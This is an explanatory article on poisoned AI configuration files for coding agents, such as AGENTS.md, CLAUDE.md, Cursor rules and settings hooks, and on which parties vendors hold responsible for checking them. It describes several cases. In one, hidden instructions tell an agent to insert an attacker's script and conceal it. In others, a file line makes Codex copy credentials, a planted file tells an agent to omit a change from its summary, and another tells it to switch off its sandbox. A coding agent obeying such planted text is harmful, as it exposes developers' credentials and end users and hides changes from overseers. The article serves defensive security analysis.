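# Who should check shared AI configuration files for poisoning and hidden instructions

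## Shared configuration files and how coding agents use them

A coding agent is an AI tool that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands for a developer, whereas a chatbot returns text that the developer must copy into place. Well-known examples of coding agents are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Anthropic describes the agent's work as a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, repeated until the task is done. The agent's actions in each round depend on the text its language model receives, some of which comes from files in the project.

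A shared configuration file is any file, passed between people or projects, that a coding agent loads to decide how to behave. Each Claude Code session, for example, begins with an empty context window (the model's working memory), so without such a file the developer would have to explain the build commands and house style every time. A team that writes these down once and stores the file with the code gives every member's agent the same instructions. Whoever can write the file can therefore direct the agents that load it, and developers, tool vendors and security researchers disagree about who should check its contents.

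### Instruction files and settings files

An instruction file is a shared configuration file written in ordinary language, usually a few pages of lightly formatted text, which the model interprets. Typical lines are "Use 2-space indentation" or an instruction to run the tests before saving a change. A settings file is written in a machine-readable format and sets permissions or names programs to start. The software around the model applies these settings regardless of how the model interprets them.

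Cursor, an AI code editor, was early to offer instruction files. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor moved from a single free-form file, .cursorrules, to a folder of smaller rule files, .cursor/rules, each of which can apply to only part of a project. Cursor declared the older format legacy in February 2025 but kept supporting it. Other vendors chose different filenames, so developers who used several tools had to maintain several copies of the same advice.

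AGENTS.md grew out of complaints about this in May 2025. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, names OpenAI, Sourcegraph, Google, Cursor and Factory as the companies that shaped the format. She cites the project's own count of more than 20,000 open-source repositories (project folders stored with their change history) using it by that September. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), the agent reads AGENTS.md as well as GitHub's own copilot-instructions.md and two competitors' files, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. In a post of 18 September 2026, reproduced in Sarajčić's *I don't want AGENTS.md* (2026), Claude Code's developers announced that from version 2.1.277 it loads AGENTS.md wherever a folder has no CLAUDE.md. One file can now steer the agents of most large vendors, including agents whose users never asked for it.

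Augment Code, itself a tool vendor, points out that the AGENTS.md specification does not define which file takes precedence when several apply, so two agents that both read AGENTS.md may follow different rules in the same repository without anyone noticing.

Skills are a newer kind of instruction file. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task such as deploying a website. Its main file is SKILL.md. Claude Code gives the model a list of available skills at the start of a session, then adds the full text of a skill when the task seems to need it or the user names it.

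The settings file .mcp.json lists MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect to an agent through the Model Context Protocol and give it extra tools, such as access to a database or a company's chat system. Some servers run on a remote machine. The agent starts local ones on the developer's own computer, using the command in the file. The other main settings file for Claude Code, .claude/settings.json, can let the agent run certain commands without asking, set environment variables (values that other programs read when they run), switch on plugins and define hooks. A hook is an action, often a shell command, that the software runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as when a session starts or a file edit ends. A plugin bundles skills, hooks and MCP servers into one installable package.

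| File | Kind | What it holds | Tools that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| .cursorrules, .cursor/rules | Instruction file | Rules for a project or part of one | Cursor |
| AGENTS.md | Instruction file | Project instructions for any agent | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot; Claude Code by default only without a CLAUDE.md |
| CLAUDE.md | Instruction file | Project instructions | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's coding agent |
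| copilot-instructions.md | Instruction file | Project instructions | GitHub Copilot |
| SKILL.md | Instruction file | How to do one task, often with scripts alongside | Claude Code and other tools that support the Agent Skills standard |
| .mcp.json | Settings file | MCP servers to start or contact | Claude Code |
| .claude/settings.json | Settings file | Permissions, hooks, plugins, environment variables | Claude Code |

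The two kinds overlap. A skill is written in prose but can include scripts. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files by effect instead of format: some execute code, some instruct the agent, some connect it to outside services, and some extend the tool with third-party code. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warn defenders that a file that instructs the agent can do damage without exploit code.

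### What happens when a session starts

Claude Code is the main example here because it has the most detailed public documentation. When a developer starts the agent from a terminal in a project folder, it first looks for instruction files. According to Anthropic, the agent collects every CLAUDE.md from the current folder and all the folders above it and joins them into one text, with the nearest file last. A CLAUDE.md can import other files by naming their paths, and those files can import more, up to four steps deep. The agent loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when it opens something there. If the current folder and those above it contain no CLAUDE.md, the agent collects AGENTS.md files in the same way.

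Coding agents can also load configuration files outside a repository. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that many people start an agent in their Downloads folder to work on a file they have just saved, and that the agent treats any AGENTS.md there as project instructions.

Before loading everything, the agent may ask whether the user trusts the folder. Claude Code asks this in interactive sessions the first time someone opens a folder, and it remembers the answer. Until the user answers, it holds back some of what the repository supplies, including rules that would let commands run without approval. Claude Code also asks for separate approval of the servers in .mcp.json, though some sessions skip this step. Another prompt covers instruction files that import text from outside the project. Automated runs show no trust prompt. According to Google's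 *Trusted Folders*, in a folder the user has not trusted, Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers, ignores the project's environment file and loads no custom commands.

Next, the instruction files enter the model's context. Claude Code first sends its own standing instructions as a "system prompt", then sends the contents of CLAUDE.md as a message in the conversation, alongside what the user types. Before sending CLAUDE.md, it removes HTML comments, which a formatted view of the file would not show, unless they are inside a code block. The agent still sees these comments if it later opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

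Settings files take effect without passing through the model. Anthropic advises teams to commit .claude/settings.json (store it in the repository) "so everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks, and plugins". Permission lists from different files combine, so a project's file can allow more than the developer has allowed personally. However, a project file cannot switch off permission checks altogether, and an employer can install managed settings that override all lower-priority settings.

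A settings file can start programs before the developer has typed anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed this for both Codex and Claude Code. Once the user had accepted the trust prompt, the programs ran without a response from the model or a request to approve a command. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that a project's MCP servers can start in this way in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Codex now treats hooks more strictly than the rest of a project's settings. It records a fingerprint of each hook's definition and asks for a review when the definition is new or has changed, but the fingerprint does not cover the contents of any script that the hook calls.

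### Text to follow and text to read

Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels. For instance, a well-built database program sends the query separately from the customer's name, so the database doesn't run a command that a customer types into the name field. A language model instead receives the system prompt, the user's request, the instruction files, the source code and any web page the agent fetches as a single sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model learns in training to give some parts more weight than others, but this learned tendency can fail.

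Anthropic warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with a CLAUDE.md file, and that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Anything that must happen every time belongs in a hook or a permission setting. Because compliance is uncertain even for legitimate instructions, developers also cannot be sure that the model will ignore hostile ones.

Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which a model follows commands hidden in text it was only meant to read, typically a web page or code comment. A malicious instruction file is harder to handle because the agent is supposed to obey the file. To resist the attack, the model has to detect that instructions in the file came from the wrong person or serve a harmful purpose. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra add that an agent may carry out such instructions as a first step in another task, without the developer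 having read them.

A poisoned file is a shared configuration file containing instructions or settings meant to harm its users. This content may be plainly visible or hidden. A hidden instruction is text that the model receives but a person viewing the file would not see or notice, as in the Rules File Backdoor of 2025.

### How the files travel

Shared configuration files most often spread through the repository itself. A developer who clones a project (copies it to a local machine) or forks it (makes a separate copy on the code host) receives its configuration files along with the code. On code hosts such as GitHub, which store and display projects, an outsider can also propose a change to these files through a pull request. If a maintainer accepts it, everyone who updates their copy receives the altered file.

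Developers also take files from strangers. Community collections such as awesome-cursorrules offer ready-made rules for common programming frameworks. Registries, the directories and marketplaces for rules, skills and plugins, distribute larger packages. A project's settings file can also name a plugin marketplace, though Claude Code ignores the entry until the user trusts the folder.

Content also moves between tools. When a developer asks Claude Code to generate a CLAUDE.md, it reads any Cursor rules and Copilot instructions already in the project and adds the relevant parts to the new file. A sentence written for Cursor can therefore end up in a file with a different name and a different apparent author.

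### What developers put in Cursor rules, and where it comes from

Two research groups have examined Cursor rules at scale. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) studied 401 open-source repositories containing 1,876 rule files in the newer format. They searched an index of GitHub projects with at least one star (a user's bookmark), but the sample leans towards popular software, averaging about 7,000 stars. They classified the lines of 30 repositories by hand, checked that a language model's labels agreed substantially with their own, and then had the model label the rest.

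Most of the content in these files resembles ordinary documentation. General guidelines appeared in 89% of the repositories studied, project descriptions in 85% and coding conventions in 84%. Only half contained directives aimed specifically at the model, such as a role to adopt or a sequence of steps to follow. The longest file had 11,076 lines.

In the sample, 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates of lines elsewhere. Excluding repositories that completely duplicated another, the average was 16.3% per repository, and the ten highest exceeded 96%. Jiang and Nam examined the duplicates by hand and traced them to the documentation of project dependencies, similar projects and template collections. Directives to the model, which bear most directly on what an agent does, had a higher share of duplicates than other content. The overall figure is a rough measure of copying because exact matching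 counts stock phrases that people wrote independently and misses copied lines that someone reworded.

Sun and colleagues studied a broader sample of 12,110 files in the older .cursorrules format, from 11,427 repositories, most of them small. Of the repositories, 68.5% had a single maintainer, and the researchers suspect that many were toy projects. Most of the files (95.8%) had only one contributor, and 67.3% never changed after they were created. Of the commits that added a rules file, 60.7% touched more than ten files and only 14.9% added the rules file by itself.

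The group read 65 randomly chosen files more closely, 14 of them in the newer format. Of the passages they classified, 30.4% gave advice on code quality and about 4.4% gave guidance related to security. Another 1.5% were what they call security smells, such as a default secret key or a link to a private workspace written into the file. They acknowledge that a sample of 65 cannot represent the whole population.

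Neither group looked for poisoned files or measured whether anyone reviewed the rules before adopting them. The studies do show that in the small projects that dominate the larger sample, anyone checking the file would usually be checking the work of one author, and the file often comes in as part of a large batch. Nobody has comparable figures for private company code or for skills, although Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that submissions of risky or malicious skill files to VirusTotal, Google's malware-analysis service, have risen steadily since the start of 2026.

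### Who could check a file on its way to the agent

Several parties can inspect a shared configuration file before a model acts on it. A template's author can vouch for it and keep control of the account that publishes it. A project's maintainer can read a proposed change before accepting it, and the code host can examine the file when storing it or make suspicious text visible when displaying it. A registry can vet what it lists. Anthropic, for example, reviews connectors (MCP servers that users add to their accounts) before adding them to its directory, but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server.

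The developer who receives the file can read it before opening the folder or answering the trust prompt. An employer can restrict what agents on its machines may load. The tool vendor decides which files its agent loads, what the agent removes from them and when it prompts the user. The model may detect a harmful instruction and not follow it. Any person or company along this route can also run a scanner, which is software that inspects shared configuration files for signs of poisoning. The dispute is about which of these parties should have to check, and whether a check at that point would find anything.

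## Disclosed cases of poisoned files

Whether a check would find anything depends on what poisoned files look like in practice. Public reports include both demonstrations, in which researchers poison their own file and watch what an agent does with it, and attacks, in which someone plants a file where strangers' agents will load it. A successful demonstration shows that a technique worked on the version tested, but not whether criminals use it. Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. These companies usually describe a file's contents specifically enough for others to check, but their estimates of how common or undetectable an attack is warrant more caution.

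### Demonstrations by researchers

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes the Rules File Backdoor, a demonstration by the security company Pillar Security. It used a Cursor rule file that appears to hold ordinary advice on writing web pages in HTML but also contains instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the agent produced one that loaded a script from a site under the attacker's control, and its reply did not mention the script. Such a script runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page, so the harm would reach beyond the developer.

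Besides requesting the script, the hidden text presented the addition as a security requirement, to get past the model's training against harmful actions, and instructed the agent not to mention the change in its replies. Pillar showed the same sequence in GitHub Copilot.

A developer who opened the rule file would have seen nothing wrong. Neither would a maintainer who reviewed it as a pull request, because GitHub's review page did not show the characters either. But the script was visible in the finished web page's code. Karliner calls the attack "virtually invisible to developers and security teams", but also advises them to check generated code for unexpected links to outside resources. Anyone who did so here would have found the script, though this check is harder when an agent has just written several thousand lines than it is for a one-page website.

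Karliner reports successful runs in both products but gives no success rate and names no victim. The runs date from early 2025, and both the products and their underlying models have changed since. Karliner also lists other possible harms, such as rules that make an agent choose weak encryption or leak database passwords, but Pillar did not report testing these. The claim that a poisoned rule persists is better supported, since rule files are copied with the repository. Pillar informed Cursor in February 2025 and GitHub in March, and both replied that users were responsible for checking.

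In July 2026 the security company Backslash Security published *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026), a demonstration that needed no hidden text. Waizman added one readable sentence to AGENTS.md, worded as a project standard, that required the agent to run a command before every task. The command copied the developer's Amazon cloud credentials into a temporary file. Waizman then started Codex in its non-interactive mode, which companies use for automated jobs and which does not ask for approval of individual commands, and told it to say hello. Codex copied the credentials and then printed the greeting.

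The session's log recorded the copying as a step that the project required. Waizman considers the output indistinguishable from a clean run, though the command can appear in the stream where programs print errors and status messages. Someone who read the log closely could therefore have noticed it, but people choose the non-interactive mode so that nobody has to watch. There was a better chance of catching the problem earlier, in AGENTS.md, because the file had only two lines and one of them named the credentials file.

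Nothing left the machine under the default settings, although the title of Waizman's report refers to exfiltration. Codex ran in a sandbox that blocked network access and limited where it could write, but not what it could read. Waizman's tests also reached the files that hold npm login tokens and Git settings. To steal any of this data, an attacker would have needed a user who had switched on network access, or another way to collect the copy. Current versions of Codex refuse a preliminary command aimed at a known credentials file. Waizman suspects that a disguised command or a series of innocent-looking steps might still get through, but lists these as open questions.

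An attacker can poison AGENTS.md without access to the repository, because any program that can write to the project folder can create or change the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with a malicious code library. When the library detects that it is running in Codex's environment, it writes an AGENTS.md that tells the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the developer's program and leave the change out of the pull request summary. Reading the project's instruction files beforehand would not have helped, because the poisoned one did not yet exist. A malicious library already running on a developer's machine can do a good deal of damage without an agent, but the poisoned file also lets it alter the product under the agent's name.

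### The Miasma worm

Attackers used coding agents well before they began planting files for those agents on a large scale. In August 2025, the malware in an attack on Nx, a tool for building software, ran the agents already installed on victims' machines to search for passwords and keys. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that the attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts. In April 2026, criminals tampered with software packages for SAP's business systems, in a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. Crosley's *AI Agent Config Security Is Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the packages stole credentials and left start-up commands in Claude Code's hooks and in the task settings of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Those commands stayed in place after the package was removed.

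Miasma belongs to the same family. It is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. An earlier version, found in Red Hat's packages, planted settings only for Claude Code and VS Code. On 3 June 2026, a newer version published 57 malicious packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, and at the same time wrote directly to repositories on GitHub. The fullest primary account of the GitHub attacks is *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) by SafeDep, which sells tools that detect malicious packages.

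In mantine-datatable, an open-source project with about 1,200 stars, the Miasma worm made a single commit titled as a routine dependency update. The commit updated no dependencies and instead added a 4.3 MB program and five small launchers for it. Hooks in the settings files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran the program when a session started. A VS Code task ran it when someone opened the folder, and an altered test script ran it when someone tested the project. For Cursor, the worm added an instruction file with a plain English rule that the agent had to run the program to set up the project. Miasma thus used both kinds of shared configuration file, and only the Cursor rule depended on the model's compliance.

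The program unpacked malware that searched the machine for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and posted what it found to public GitHub repositories that the attackers had created. With a stolen GitHub token, a stored key that lets software act for a user without a password, the worm could write the same files into every repository the user could change. It wrote them to five of the mantine-datatable maintainer's repositories in 49 seconds.

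The launchers were short and readable, so anyone who opened one would have seen an order to run an unfamiliar program. The attackers relied on nobody opening them. Every malicious commit carried a tag that tells GitHub to skip its automated checks. In a later scan SafeDep catalogued 808 of these commits and found that all but three bore the name and email address of the project's real maintainer. The worm also gave them false dates, some as early as 2013, so that they blended into each branch's history. (A branch is a parallel version of the project within the same repository.)

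SafeDep writes that opening an infected folder runs the stealer "with no further interaction", which is slightly overstated. Its companion article, *Config Files That Run Code*, acknowledges that most of the affected tools first show a trust prompt, so a developer with a fresh clone would usually have had to answer one. A developer who had trusted the folder months earlier and then updated it may well have seen no prompt.

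#### How far it spread

On 5 June SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories across dozens of accounts, found through GitHub's code search. (The companion article gives 121.) The list included a Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask, which the attackers had accessed with a contributor's stolen token. The true number was higher, because GitHub's search covers only a repository's main branch. The search also leaves out files above about 384 KB, so the malicious program never appeared in the results. The attackers rebuilt and re-encrypted the program for different victims, which changed its digital fingerprint each time. SafeDep could still find the repositories because the small, readable launchers stayed the same.

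Six days later SafeDep checked the list again, this time looking at every branch. Of the 123 repositories, 86 still contained the live program, 21 had been cleaned by their owners, and 16 were no longer publicly visible. A new search found another 37 infected repositories that the first search had missed. This brought the number of live repositories on 11 June to 123, which matches the length of the original list by coincidence. They belonged to 56 accounts and were infected on 665 branches. Together, the original 123 and the 37 new finds mean that at least 160 repositories had carried the worm's files at some point.

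Microsoft and the better-known maintainers had cleaned up quickly. The repositories still infected belonged mostly to individuals, students and small teams, but they also included those of a bank's corporate website and a cryptocurrency exchange. Some cleanups were incomplete. The maintainers of the MeterSphere project removed the files from their main branch on 8 June, but the program was still on three other branches three days later.

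Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports 73 affected Microsoft repositories and attributes them to Hades, a version he treats as a successor to Miasma. SafeDep gives the same figure but counts the repositories as part of the Miasma campaign. This difference in naming makes totals from different companies hard to add up.

Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* lists thirteen AI coding tools, including Codex and GitHub Copilot, whose configuration the worm tries to alter on an infected machine. SafeDep's list of launchers is shorter because it covers the files that the worm left in repositories. Phoenix Security also says that where a tool uses instruction files, Miasma appends a plain-language instruction to the existing file. The poisoned text then sits at the end of a document that the developer wrote and has no particular reason to reread.

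#### How it got in, and what harm it did

SafeDep could not at first say how the attackers had gained access. GitHub's logs later showed that they had got into one account, belonging to the maintainer of mantine-datatable, with a token that GitHub's command-line program had created in January. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked in June because he had never revoked the program's authorisation. SafeDep thinks a compromised npm package had stolen the token some weeks earlier, which is likely but unproven. Nobody has published an explanation for most of the other accounts.

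The harm from the planted files themselves is harder to establish. The worm stole credentials, and SafeDep found one GitHub account with more than 200 repositories set up to receive them. But the same stealer also spread through npm packages, which need no coding agent, and it is impossible to tell from a set of stolen passwords which launcher had run. The number of infected repositories shows only where the worm wrote its files, and it is unknown how many people lost credentials because their agent loaded one. SafeDep offers GitHub stars as a rough guide to how many developers had copies of a project, and the first maintainer's five repositories had 1,459 stars between them. But many people star projects they never download, or download projects they never open in an agent.

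Someone has published what appears to be Miasma's source code, so others can now repeat the attack with little work. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes a general kit for such attacks that can, among other things, poison AI tools' configuration. SafeDep says criminals released Mini Shai-Hulud's code in the same way, and thinks this probably encouraged further attacks. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* concludes that attackers now target AI configuration files deliberately.

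### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an incident involving a single customer. Forever's monitoring software stopped a coding agent from installing an npm package known to be malicious. Forever's researchers traced the instruction to install it to a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running.

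*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a plain-text AGENTS.md file that looked like a long set of engineering guidelines but contained harmful instructions near the end. These directed Codex to add a helper program to its own settings, and starting that program would install a malicious package. They also directed Codex to open a second session with approval requests and the sandbox switched off. Because Codex's settings apply to the whole machine, the helper would have started again in later sessions, in any folder, and deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have removed it.

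Anyone who opened the file and read to the end could have seen all of this, but nobody at the customer knew the file existed. Forever could not find out how it had arrived. Its theory is that a website put it there, because a web page can start a download and choose the file's name and contents. Forever built such a page to show that this works. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, and Brave asked for approval first. Forever's claim that the file arrives "silently" is therefore not quite accurate for these browsers. The experiment shows that this route exists but is no evidence that the file on the customer's machine came that way.

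Forever says that it blocked the installation before any code ran, so the incident caused no known damage. It is uncertain what the package would have done. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware for Windows, whereas the file's instructions relied on a program that exists only on Apple computers.

Forever then ran the attacker's file against Codex on an isolated virtual machine, and the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, Forever replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. It ran the real package once. For Claude Code, Forever wrote its own CLAUDE.md to redirect the agent's traffic to a server that Forever controlled. This exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Forever concludes that Claude was harder to fool, which may be true, but the two percentages cannot be used to rank the agents because the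 tests used different files, written by different authors for different goals.

Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside a Downloads folder. These customers are companies, and a company presumably counts if even one employee does this, so the share of developers who do it could be far lower. Cornelißen points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, that its article doubles as advertising, and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The new element in the incident is the delivery through a folder that websites can write to. Forever presents the incident as a kind of attack that the industry had not documented, but Backslash had shown three months earlier that Codex would carry out a harmful command from an AGENTS.md file.

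### Invisible text in real attacks

Few, if any, confirmed attacks on real users have hidden invisible text in an instruction file. The two attacks with the most detailed public accounts used readable files instead: Miasma's launchers and the file in the Downloads folder. People overlooked Miasma's launchers because of a dull commit title or a false date, and overlooked the other attack because the document was long and tedious.

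Another campaign may have relied on bulk. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files*, mention that in late October the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files, and that the attackers had used about 13 MB of padding. This second-hand account, from a small company's blog, does not establish whether any agent followed the instructions or whether anyone was harmed.

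The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that invisible text is harmless. Victims who cannot see the instruction have little to report, and an attack like Pillar's would leave only an odd line in the finished product, which the owner might attribute to an agent's mistake. Still, attackers have evidently succeeded without invisible text. A tool that searched only for invisible characters would have missed both the Miasma launchers and the Downloads-folder file, while a person who read either carefully would have had a fair chance of noticing something wrong.

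| Case | Date | Hidden or readable | Kind of file | Demonstration or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules File Backdoor | March 2025 | Hidden (invisible characters) | Instruction file | Demonstration |
| Miasma worm | June 2026 | Readable launchers for an encrypted program | Both | Attack |
| Backslash's test of Codex | July 2026 | Readable | Instruction file | Demonstration |
| AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder | October 2026 | Readable, near the end of a long document | Instruction file that directed the agent to change its settings | Attack, stopped before any code ran |

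## The position that users must check the files they load

Several vendors hold that users should check the shared configuration files they load. They have said so mostly in replies to security researchers who reported poisoned files as product flaws, telling them that the product worked as intended. The vendors generally accept that the attacks work, but they argue that the user chooses which projects to trust, and that an agent acting on a trusted project's files is doing what the user asked.

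### What vendors have told researchers

Pillar Security reported the Rules File Backdoor to Cursor on 26 February 2025. According to Karliner's timeline, Cursor answered on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that there was no vulnerability on its side. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

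In its reply, Cursor held users responsible for the rule file. GitHub addressed only the code that Copilot produces, so a user could follow its advice fully without ever opening the rule file.

OpenAI gave another reason in August 2025, when it responded to NVIDIA's report of a malicious library that writes its own AGENTS.md. OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond what a compromised library already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attack only works if the library is already running code. The reasoning does not apply to a poisoned file that arrives in a pull request or a download, because the attacker uses that file to gain access in the first place.

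Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a project containing a file whose name was an instruction to Copilot Chat, an assistant extension for VS Code. Copilot Chat received the name along with the user's question, opened the file and ran a script that sent data to an outside site, though not on every attempt. Microsoft, which maintains the extension, replied on 3 October 2025 that this matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the trust prompt in VS Code.

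In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor told OpenAI that a project's settings file could start a program as soon as a Codex user accepted the trust prompt. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* quotes OpenAI's reply from two days later: "End-user already accepting the risk. This is working intended."

Anthropic made the same argument more fully that spring, after Adversa AI's TrustFall report showed MCP servers starting once the user accepted the trust prompt. In Adversa AI's account, Anthropic declined the report because choosing "Yes, I trust this folder" means consenting to the full project configuration, including .mcp.json and .claude/settings.json. Anthropic contrasted this with a flaw it patched in October 2025, which let a project's servers start before the prompt appeared. By its reasoning, code crosses the security boundary only if it runs before the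 user answers. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but disputes that users know what they are agreeing to.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) quotes a longer statement of Anthropic's position. The article gives the example of a maintainer who trusted their own project months ago and now switches to a stranger's branch to review a pull request. Opening Claude Code then starts the program named in that branch's .mcp.json. Immersive Labs reports no separate prompt for the server, although Anthropic's November documentation describes one. Anthropic answered that trust in a folder covers its configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches, as in VS Code. A malicious change to an already trusted repository is therefore outside the trust prompt's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to stop.

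Other reports that spring received similar answers. In April 2026, Anthropic classed one attack as out of scope. In that attack, a malicious npm package rewrote the user's own Claude Code configuration to steal login tokens. VentureBeat sees a pattern in which Anthropic treats the user's decision to trust as the security boundary.

### What the published rules cover

Vendors state their positions more precisely in their security documentation and in the rules of their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company may still act on a problem that its bounty excludes. GitHub, for instance, added a warning about hidden text seven weeks after telling Pillar that users were responsible.

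GitHub also has the most explicit statement of the users' duty. *Raising the bar*, a 2026 post about its bug bounty, describes a model of "shared responsibility". GitHub says it scans for malicious content and reviews some of it by hand, but cannot vouch for all of the more than 600 million repositories it hosts. The post says users must choose which repositories to trust, review content before running it, and understand that "cloning is an act of trust". It also applies this to prompt injection when the user chose to give the content to an AI tool.

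The current bounty rules for Copilot exclude reports showing only that repository files can influence its output, even through "invisible" text. To qualify, a researcher must show a concrete breach, such as Copilot exposing data from another repository or acting without a required confirmation. GitHub writes "Copilot proposes; you decide" about changes that the user approves.

In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic holds users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs an edited file. The policy excludes dependency hijacking (an attack through a library that the project uses) and social engineering. Anthropic welcomes reports of commands that get past Claude Code's permission prompts, but expects to close many as duplicates while it works on a general fix.

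Anthropic's patches follow the distinction it drew for Adversa AI. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two ways a project could run code before the user accepted the trust prompt, and Anthropic closed both. It also fixed a case in which a project's settings file made Claude Code skip the prompt, which the public vulnerability database OSV lists as *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File*. A harmful .claude/settings.json may therefore count as a vulnerability if it takes effect before the user answers the prompt, but as a feature working as intended if it takes effect afterwards.

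OpenAI asks users to review Codex's suggestions as they would any other pull request. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes protections that do not depend on this review. Codex runs in a sandbox by default and may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. OpenAI has also fixed at least one flaw in how Codex handles configuration files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) attributes the flaw to poor sanitisation of the settings. The notice does not specify whether the attack worked before the user had trusted the project.

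Google's position is clearest for Antigravity, its AI code editor. In November 2025 Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues. Google was working on them but did not pay rewards for reports of them. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* says that Google's approach was to show users a disclaimer about the risks. But Google does invite reports of code that runs after the user has switched off automatic execution, according to a rule quoted in ndevtk's *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026). In one such case, CyberScoop reports, Pillar found a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, and Google patched the flaw and paid a bounty.

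In its replies to Pillar, now 21 months old, Cursor did not say what it would accept as a vulnerability in the handling of rule files.

| Vendor | Treats as a vulnerability | Leaves to the user, or does not reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project code or settings that take effect before the user accepts the trust prompt; commands that get past a permission prompt | The whole configuration of a trusted folder, including later changes and other branches |
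| Cursor | Not stated in its 2025 replies | The contents of rule files |
| GitHub | Copilot acting without a required confirmation, or exposing another repository's data | Which repositories to clone; whether to accept Copilot's suggestions |
| Google (Antigravity) | Code that runs although the user has switched off automatic execution | Prompt injection that Google lists as a known issue |
| OpenAI | Some flaws in how Codex handles configuration files; under its safety bounty, reliable prompt injection by a third party | Programs started by the settings file of a trusted project |

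The rules have changed in different directions since 2025. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as conventional security flaws. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent into taking harmful actions or leaking data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The file from the Downloads folder easily passed that threshold in Forever Security's tests. But OpenAI gives its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples, not Codex, and does not say whether an AGENTS.md file in a trusted folder counts as third-party text.

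GitHub has become more explicit about the user's role. Its *Ineligible submissions* already excluded invisible prompt injection in May 2026, and GitHub has since added the passage about changes that a user reviews and accepts.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How we approach security* still stated, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval", as Anthropic had in 2025. Anthropic had removed the sentence by late November, but it still advised users to review suggested commands before approving them and to verify changes to critical files.

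### The case for leaving the check to users

The argument is that a shared configuration file is like a build script, and anyone who runs a stranger's build script should read it first. A Makefile, for example, is a text file that lists the commands for building a program. Someone who downloads a project and types "make" runs whatever its author wrote, with all the powers of their own account, and programmers don't expect the make tool to judge whether the commands are wise. Package managers work similarly. The install command in npm, which GitHub owns, runs scripts supplied by the packages, and GitHub treats this as expected behaviour.

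Vendors and their critics both compare configuration files to programs and agree that they can be as dangerous. Among the critics, Backslash Security tells companies to audit instruction files "like a Makefile", and Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

The vendors can also argue that a file's contents often do not show whether it is malicious. Miasma's Cursor rule told the agent to run a program to set up the project, and many legitimate projects need the same step. Immersive Labs notes that many legitimate MCP servers start by downloading and running a package, so a malicious entry can look exactly like a good one. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the file and what the project is for. A user may know that the repository came from a colleague, or from a job applicant they have never met, but the vendor does not.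 However, this knowledge helps only if the user looks closely. PromptArmor built a malicious entry that differed by two characters from an example in OpenAI's documentation.

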